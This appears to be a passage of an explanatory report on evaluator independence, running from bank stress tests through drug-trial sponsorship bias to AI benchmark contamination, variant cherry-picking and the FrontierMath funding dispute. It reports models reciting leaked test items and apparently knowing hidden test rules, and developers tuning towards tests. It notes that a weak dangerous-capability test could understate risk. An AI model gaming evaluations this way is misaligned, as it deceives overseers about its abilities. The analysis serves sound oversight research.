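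The separation is only partial because the banks supply the data. If a bank records the wrong value for the property securing a loan, the Federal Reserve's estimate will be wrong too. Some of the data also contain the bank's own judgements. In past descriptions of its corporate loan model, the Federal Reserve said that for some borrowers it started from the bank's internal credit rating. The kind of optimism that Plosser and Santos found could enter an independent model this way.

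For years the Federal Reserve described its stress test models in general terms and kept the full details from the banks. Bank trade groups sued in December 2024 to get more say in the process. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the full models and inviting comments on them. While it considered the changes, it ran the 2026 stress test but left capital requirements unchanged. Banks' total capital fell less in that test than in any since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

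The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one on September 30, 2026, to approve changes to its stress tests, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Federal Reserve will now ask for public comment every year on its recession scenarios and on major changes to its models, and it will average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it will cover only models that have been through public comment, according to 鲍's Chinese-language news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much.

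Supporters argue that outsiders can find mistakes in a model only if they can see it. The trade groups also say banks can plan better when they understand how the regulator will calculate their requirements. Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, said openness would assure the public that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and leave banks less resilient.

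Critics of publishing the regulator's model worry mainly that banks will game it. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 5% in a recession, but the model predicts 4% for one and 6% for the other. A bank with $50 billion of each has a predicted loss of $5 billion, which is correct. If the bank sees the model, it can move all $100 billion into the first kind, which lowers its predicted loss to $4 billion although it would still lose $5 billion. Keeping the model secret prevents this, just as holding out a test set prevents a developer from fitting a model to the questions.

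Keeping stress test models secret can also do harm. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which publication leads to gaming, but secrecy can make banks avoid worthwhile investments for fear of failing the test. Partial disclosure is sometimes the best policy. It works better when banks are keen to take risks, because they are then less likely to be put off investing, and when a shortage of capital would do less harm.

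One precedent for a public stress test is discouraging. Before the financial crisis, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tested them using a stress test detailed in published rules. The companies passed, but the government had to rescue them in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, blamed a model that the regulator had not updated with new data and a scenario in which house prices fell too little. Their explanation does not depend on the companies having gamed the test. The Federal Reserve's yearly comment process could reveal errors sooner but also delay corrections that banks dislike.

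Publishing the regulator's models may also make the banks' own risk models less independent of them. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned in a 2013 speech, *Stress Testing Banks*, that banks might copy the regulator's models and stop developing their own. In the resulting "model monoculture", as he called it, a single flaw could affect every bank's estimates and the official test. The correlation between the banks' errors and the regulator's would then approach 1, even if the regulator remained fully independent of the banks in funding and management.

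## How drug company control of trials shapes their results

Medicine shows more clearly than banking what happens when developers control the checks on their own products, because companies with opposite interests often test the same two drugs. The standard check is a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to either the new drug or an older drug or placebo (a dummy pill). In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking which treatment.

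### Who does what

A trial's sponsor is the company that pays for it, and usually makes or markets one of the drugs being tested. The sponsor normally writes the protocol, which sets out who may enter the trial, what doses they take, which outcomes count and how statisticians will analyse them. Nearly everyone else works from the protocol or from data the sponsor assembles.

| Party | Job | What it works from |
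|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Designs and pays for the trial, supplies the drug, usually owns the data | Its own protocol and data |
| Contract research organisation | Finds hospitals, checks records and manages data for a fee | The sponsor's protocol |
| Investigators | Doctors who enrol, treat and assess the patients | The sponsor's protocol and their own patients |
| Data monitoring board | Outside experts who review interim results and can advise stopping the trial | The sponsor's protocol and the trial's accumulating data |
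| Journal | Editors and reviewers who judge the article | The manuscript, seldom the patient data |
| Regulator | Decides whether the company may sell the drug | The protocol, reports and data that the sponsor submits |

The investigators get first-hand evidence from their patients, but each sees only a small part of the trial. They also lack managerial independence by IEEE's definition, because the sponsor has already chosen what to measure and how. Many have other ties to the industry. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* reports such ties in 132 of 195 drug trials published in 2013.

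Outsiders can rarely check the analysis of industry-funded trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 such trials. In 123 of them, only industry staff analysed the data. Just 5 made the data directly available to others.

### The size of the sponsorship effect

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled research comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. By the first ratio, if 40 of every 100 studies with other funding reported that a product worked, about 51 of every 100 company-funded studies would. The journal version, published by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues under the same title, used the same literature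 search, which ended in 2015.

Careless methods don't seem to explain why company-funded studies report more favourable results. These studies scored about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding. However, companies may pay for trials of better drugs, in which case their results would be more favourable even without bias.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues largely avoided this problem by looking at trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. They masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. Both doctors picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30.

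California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* reports that all five trials funded by Eli Lilly favoured its own drug, olanzapine, over Janssen's risperidone, while three of the four funded by Janssen favoured risperidone. The drugs can't each be better than the other for the same patients, but each company may have tested patients who suited its own drug. Doctors also judged which drug each trial favoured from its abstract, where a small difference can be presented as a clear win.

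*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) uses 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics to compare results for the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, in trials involving the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, compared with 31% on placebo. In trials without the company, the figures were 25% and 23%. The drug's advantage over placebo was therefore 14 percentage points larger when its maker was involved.

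Oostrom extended this comparison to all the drugs with a regression:

efficacy = α + β × sponsored + baseline for this drug in this pair + controls + error

"Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's own company was involved and 0 if it was not. Each drug has a separate baseline against each rival, so β, the sponsorship effect, reflects only differences between trials of the same pair. Oostrom estimated β at 0.17 standard deviations, about half of a drug's average advantage over the placebo or weakest drug in its trial (0.35).

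Oostrom restricted the data to trials after approval, in case companies had run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when results happen to look better. This lowered the estimate by 15%, but it remained statistically significant. The effect was larger, at 0.25, when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials. This makes sense, because a rival company, unlike a university, has a reason to make the drug look worse. Most of the evidence comes from antidepressant trials, and the estimate for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant.

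### How accurate data can still mislead

A sponsor can bias a trial before it starts by choosing the dose of the competing drug. Studies in the 1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Yet Heres and colleagues found trials by competitors that allowed up to 12 mg, while risperidone's own maker used 2 to 6 mg in one of its trials. Some competitors of olanzapine capped its dose at 15 mg, although 20 mg was its most effective dose. Heres and colleagues called most of the biases they found subtle and said they could not prove that any of them had changed a result.

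Dose, trial length and patient characteristics explained only about 4% of the effect that Oostrom measured, although the estimate is uncertain and the share could be as high as 45%. Her main comparison can't detect the benefit of choosing a weak competitor, because it includes only trials of the same two treatments. In a separate analysis, she found that companies did tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors, which gives them an advantage beyond the 0.17 measured in the main comparison.

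A sponsor can also leave failed trials unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured this by comparing journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Companies seeking approval for a drug must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA, whether or not they publish them.

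The FDA judged 38 of these 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published in articles that plainly reported the disappointing result. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 apparent successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA's files contained 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. The average effect, measured in standard deviations of patients' scores, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the files.

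Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. The FDA's files contained seven trials of one of these drugs, vilazodone, of which two were positive and five were negative. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals.

Failed trials don't prove that a drug is useless. Across the four newer drugs, the effect size in the FDA's files was 0.24, which a trial with 100 patients in each group would detect only about 40% of the time. But if a company publishes only its successes, the drug will look stronger and more reliable than it is.

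Selective publication may account for most of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric trials. Oostrom found that favourable results made publication much more likely when the drug's company was involved, but only slightly more likely when it was not. She then estimated how much the sponsorship effect would shrink if all the missing trials came to light, which required guesses about trials that nobody outside the companies has seen. The effect would shrink by about 90% if each trial in her data were one of four that the funder had run, and by about 50% under the milder assumption that only the unpublished trials she knew about had three hidden counterparts each.

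A company can also publish accurate results but draw a more favorable conclusion than they support. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results 17% less often in company-funded studies than in others.

### Study 329

The best-known dispute over a sponsor's choice of outcomes and wording concerns Study 329, a trial of paroxetine that SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran in the 1990s. It compared paroxetine with the older drug imipramine and with a placebo in 275 adolescents with depression. A 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for them. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the article, with limited input from the named authors.

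*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using its original protocol. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a smaller difference than the 4 points the protocol had treated as clinically meaningful. Neither paroxetine nor imipramine, the other drug tested, showed a significant benefit over placebo on any outcome in the protocol.

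The company's report and the 2001 article added four outcomes, and these were the only ones with significant results. The company said it had chosen them about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for documents confirming this but received none.

Testing more outcomes makes a chance success more likely. The company reported tests of 28. If a useless drug had an independent 5% chance of appearing to work on each, it would have a 76% chance of appearing to work on at least one. Outcomes measured in the same patients overlap, which lowers that figure but can still leave it well above 5%.

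None of this required false efficacy data. Le Noury and colleagues produced efficacy analyses that agreed with those in the company's report, but reached a different conclusion because they kept to the outcomes and tests in the protocol.

The record of harms was less reliable. The company's coding system put suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability". The article also combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group, and this obscured the difference between paroxetine and placebo. The article reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in 5 of 93 patients on paroxetine and 1 of 87 on placebo. The reanalysis counted 11 and 2, partly because it included the period when patients were coming off the drugs.

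These counts affect whether the danger looks like chance. By a standard statistical test (Fisher's exact test), a drug with no effect would produce a gap at least as unusual as 5 against 1 about one time in five, and one at least as unusual as 11 against 2 about one time in fifty. Le Noury and colleagues did not run such tests because they knew of no valid way to interpret them for harms. They criticised the original authors for dismissing harms that were not statistically significant.

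Le Noury and colleagues, who did the reanalysis, disclosed competing interests of their own. One was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents for a class action over the trial. To limit bias, they coded the harms without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they made their data available for others to check. GSK denied that the 2001 article was "false, fraudulent or misleading".

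In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of paroxetine (Paxil) for adolescents. The journal that published Study 329 attached an expression of concern to the article in 2025, but a judge later dismissed a lawsuit seeking its retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'*.

### Registration, monitoring boards and shared data

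Trial registration means publicly recording a trial and its planned outcomes before the first patient enrolls. This makes it harder to hide failed trials or changes to the planned outcomes. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began requiring registration as a condition of publication.

Bias has fallen since then. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Turner and colleagues found in 2022 that companies had openly reported 47% of the negative trials of newer antidepressants, up from 11% for older ones. The gap between the average effect sizes in journals and in FDA files fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

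Registration may not be the only cause of the improvement. A 2007 US law also required companies to report trial results publicly, though Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half complied. The newer antidepressant trials were about three times as large as the older ones, and a large trial may be harder to leave unpublished.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides weaker evidence. It covers 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, only 2 of 25 did.

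This comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, since medical care and research practice also changed. If ordinary treatment improves, for example, a new drug has less room to improve on it. The trials also had government funding, and industry co-funding made no clear difference to their results. So the study suggests that freedom to choose outcomes late can mislead even researchers with nothing to sell, but it provides little evidence of how much registration restrains companies.

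Data monitoring boards see results while a trial is running and can recommend stopping it if it is harming patients. They don't usually choose the comparison drug or decide what gets published, so they can do little about most of the biases described above.

A trial's monitoring board can still correct a sponsor if it can also report to someone else. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board warned the company and US health agencies that the figure might rest on outdated data. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the warning public, and AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76% within days.

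Sharing patient data lets outsiders test the choices behind a published result, but the form of access can limit how much they check. GSK gave Le Noury and colleagues about 77,000 pages of patient records through a remote desktop that effectively only one person could use. They reviewed the records of only 93 of the 275 patients and found 50 harmful events missing from the company's listings. Their reanalysis appeared 14 years after the original article.

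### The regulator and its fees

Companies applying for FDA approval submit data on individual patients, so the agency doesn't have to rely on voluntary sharing. Its statisticians can rerun the main analysis by the method in the protocol, and they can see failed trials that never reached a journal. This is why Turner and colleagues could use the FDA's files as their standard of comparison.

This reanalysis corrects selective reporting better than it corrects flaws in the trial itself. It can't make up for a sponsor's choice of a weak comparison or an unsuitable dose. It also can't recover a harmful event that nobody copied from the hospital's records into the data, unless inspectors check those records.

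The FDA's judgement may not reach doctors either. The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, but US doctors are allowed to prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses. SmithKline Beecham sent the Study 329 article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

Drug companies help pay for this review. Under a 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays the FDA when it applies for approval. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. The company can't choose its reviewers or take its application to a more lenient US agency, and it doesn't get the fee back if the FDA refuses approval after a full review. A single company therefore has much less leverage over the FDA than a client has over a consultant it can replace.

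Critics object that the FDA still depends on the industry as a whole. Company fees supply roughly two-thirds of its budget for reviewing human drugs. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates goals with the industry, including review deadlines. Supporters reply that the fees paid for more reviewers and ended long delays that kept useful drugs from patients.

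The review deadlines attached to the fees may affect the quality of FDA decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. Even if the finding is right, a funder could change the deadlines without giving up fees. This distinction between the fees and their terms also matters for proposals to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund.

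### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers have many of the same opportunities as drug companies to skew results in their favor. They can choose a weak competing model, run it with poor settings, pick the measure on which their own model does best, or publish only the flattering scores. None of these requires false data. But the figure of 0.17 standard deviations comes from trials of psychiatric drugs, so it can't serve as an estimate of bias in AI testing.

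Trials also have advantages that AI tests often lack. A late-stage trial normally tests the same pill that is sold, whereas a developer can change a model, its instructions or its safeguards after an evaluation. Trials measure outcomes in patients, even if a depression score is an imperfect measure of health, while many AI tests use puzzles or simulated tasks to predict what a model would do in real use. A drug company also needs the regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug, so it has a strong reason to hand over its data. An AI evaluator usually has no comparable power to block a release.

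Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities most closely resembles the part of a drug trial that looks for harm. A company testing whether its drug works wants to find a difference, so a small or insensitive trial can keep it from showing a benefit. When the company tests for side effects, it benefits from finding none, and a small trial or vague coding of side effects makes that more likely. An AI developer also benefits from finding nothing when it tests whether its model can help with a cyberattack. Registering the test in advance would stop the developer from hiding a bad result, but it wouldn't make a weak test better at finding the danger.

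## Test questions that developers own, pay for or have seen

An AI developer can run the same test on its model many times before outsiders see a score. The meaning of that score depends on what the developer already knew about the questions.

Developers get to know test questions in several ways. The questions may end up in the model's training data. A developer may use its test scores to guide work on the next version, or test many versions and publish only the best result. Some developers pay for a benchmark and own it, so they can decide who else sees it. Even an evaluator who writes questions in secret usually has to send them to the developer's servers to get the model's answers.

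### Training on the test

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Contamination happens when test questions or answers get into that text or guide the model's development in some other way. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an unusually direct way to detect whether a model saw test questions during training. The researchers used base models, which have finished the first and largest stage of training and continue any text they receive. They gave each model a few solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same test, in their original order and with the right answers, although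 none of these had been in its input. It also reproduced a typo, "examble".

The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced all of it along with the reference answer. ERNIE did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9% and zero. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions.

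| Base model | Original average | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE dropped from first place to last. Its lower score isn't an estimate of its real ability, because it might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On HumanEval, the rule cut its score from 100% to less than 4%, which is probably too harsh. The method also misses any question that a model memorised but didn't recite.

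### Tuning towards the test

A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its questions. For example, the developer might write thousands of similar problems, or choose the mix of training data that gives the best score. Searching the training data for copied questions would not detect this, so researchers look for models that do much worse when a familiar task changes slightly.

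The MaxxBench benchmark alters the requirements or starting code of 89 known programming tasks. In tests for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of each drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

Kimi also seemed to have information about some of the hidden tests that scored its work. When researchers prompted it to list its instructions for a task on writing four-part harmony in the style of Bach, it included a vocal range for each voice. Those ranges were in the hidden tests but not in the instructions. A model trained on choral music might guess such ranges, so the comparison with its predecessor is better evidence. When the two models solved 63 tasks normally, an automated judge found apparent hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output on nine tasks and in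 Kimi K3's on one.

### Giving questions away by using them

An evaluator who tests a model through an API sends every question to the developer's computers. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could hire experts to work out the answers or write similar problems for training.

Data-retention terms reduce this risk. Large developers' standard business terms generally rule out training on API traffic unless the customer agrees, but they let the developer keep records for a limited time, often 30 days, to look for misuse. Some customers can get "zero data retention", under which the developer doesn't store questions and answers after replying. An evaluator needs suitable terms from every company that handles the questions, including any cloud firm that hosts the model.

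Such terms make accidental contamination less likely, but an outsider can't easily confirm that a company follows them. A court can also override a promise to delete data. In 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep records that it would normally have deleted, although the order did not cover customers with zero data retention.

Evaluators can keep test questions hidden from developers by running models with downloadable weights on their own machines. For other models, some evaluators accept some risk of exposure. The organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests use one hidden set of questions for commercial models on outside servers and another for contest entries that run offline.

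### FrontierMath

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with more than 60 mathematicians on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that would typically take a specialist hours to solve. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these 300 and can see the solutions to all but a held-out set. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

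Epoch announced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

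In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and many believed that only Epoch would use them. Others in the discussion pointed out that some contributors worried about the dangers of AI and might have refused to write problems that could help a developer improve its models.

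Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. Epoch later clarified that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically.

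Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A written agreement would have been easier to enforce, but a ban on training doesn't stop a company from scoring each trial version of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise its score. Rival developers who lacked access to the problems could not do this. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

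The critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on a held-out set. Epoch's test of the released o3 later gave a much lower score, for reasons discussed below.

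That held-out set was still unfinished in January 2025. Besiroglu had described it as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch's statement said that OpenAI would own the set's 50 problems and receive the questions without the solutions. A company with the questions could still pay mathematicians to solve them. The set is also small. A model that truly solves 25% of such problems would usually score between about 13% and 37% on 50 of them, so the set could reveal that a model had memorised the answers to the other problems, but not that it had gained a few points from tuning.

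OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now discloses this next to the results and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. In June 2026, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems then in the benchmark (42%) because of errors. Only 12 problems had been public, so few outsiders could have found the mistakes sooner.

### The best of 27

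A developer can raise a model's score by choosing which results to publish, even without seeing any of the questions in advance. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts millions of these votes into a score for each model. If two models' scores differ by 17 points, users should prefer the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time.

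Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million contests between models on Chatbot Arena. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 in the first quarter of 2025. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped, so they could report only their best results.

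Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Each one's score will still be too high or too low, because only some users vote on it. If these errors follow a bell curve, any one variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest score is 2.0 standard errors too high.

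The standard error depends on the number of votes and is about 6 points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The uncertainty ranges that Singh and colleagues reported for their own small experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 6 points | Excess if the standard error is 11 points |
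|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 | 25 |

In that experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

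The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy published in March 2024. They also correctly noted that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, but a developer who picks the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

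The operators had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported, in separate passages, gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. The operators replied that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Their own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 13 in the table. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that supports the operators' position, adds that new votes gradually remove the bias. If a winning variant gets as many votes after its release as it had before, half of the bias remains.

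The note also distinguishes luck from real differences between variants, and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. This defence holds only if the version that wins votes is the one the public gets, and if the site's votes are a good measure of quality. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for conversation instead of the version it had released for download.

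The programmer Simon Willison objected that the first reply from LMArena's operators had skipped the main point, which was that letting companies discard bad scores rewards them for gaming the site. LMArena has since said that if a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model collected 2,000 new votes.

Picking the best-scoring variant of a model creates a more lasting bias when the benchmark is fixed. With 500 questions and a true score of 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would score about 54.5% if their errors were independent. An outside evaluator who runs the same 500 questions will get roughly the same inflated score, because the variant was picked for doing well on those questions. On 500 new questions of the same kind, it would score about 50%.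 On a test for dangerous abilities, the developer would prefer the variant with the lowest score, and an evaluator who reused the questions would get roughly the same misleadingly low result.

### Who gets the voters' questions

Private variants also collect data, because each one receives users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received a combined 29.7%. A developer that hosts its own model sees every question the site sends to that model, whereas one that relies on another company for hosting could request only 20% of the data involving its models.

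These questions help a developer prepare because users repeat some of them. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site's users, and another language model judged the answers.

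| Share of training data from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without improving general knowledge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the site itself. It also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the researchers' 8.9% covered only models with fully open code and data. Adding those with downloadable weights brings their figure to 38.6%.

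Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began their inquiry when one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few contests.

### SWE-bench Verified

A developer can also help build a benchmark that others use. SWE-bench gives a model the code of an open-source Python program and a description of a real fault in it, and the model must write a repair that passes hidden tests. In August 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human programmers had checked. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted the new version partly for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities, including the ability to act without supervision.

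Eighteen months later, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working repairs.

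OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their instructions alone. On one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three reproduced some original repairs or problem details word for word. Gemini did so for one problem with no information about the task except its identification number.

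OpenAI's audit is harder to dismiss as self-serving because it included evidence against OpenAI's own model. Epoch AI, an outside group, had also estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". But OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, which tends to turn up tests that are too strict. The audit would mostly miss tests that accept faulty repairs and so make models look better than they are.

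OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the programs' revision histories.

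### The gap between public and private scores

If developers fit models to published questions, the models should do better on them than on similar questions kept private. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, tested whether this comparison can catch cheating. Its creators released 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. They then built two cheating systems. One received the released cases and answers along with each question, and they trained the other on those cases. Both were nearly perfect on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

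Ordinary models may show no such gap. *GIM* (2026) compared public and private scores for 47 model configurations on a benchmark of mixed reasoning tasks. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public questions. However, few models could have trained on those questions if they were still new at the time.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on original and paraphrased questions from four older benchmarks. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test. These models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording, after an adjustment for how paraphrasing changes difficulty. Among 47 public models, the median difference was zero and the largest was 16 points, for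 Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on a set of school mathematics problems. Ranking the models by their scores on the paraphrased questions gave almost the same order as ranking them by their original scores, with a correlation of 0.997.

These 47 models came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that leaked questions had put ERNIE in first place. A stable ranking is also of little use in a safety test, where the evaluator needs to know whether one model has crossed a threshold. If contamination added 10 points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, but the evaluator would be comparing an inflated score with the threshold.

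Private questions can also miss some of the effects of training on a test. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose developers deliberately trained one version on benchmark questions. That version also improved on some benchmarks left out of its training, by up to 17 points on a healthcare test. Some of this improvement may be real learning, and some may be practice with the format. Comparing public and private scores cannot separate the two, because both raise the private score.

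### Defences and their limits

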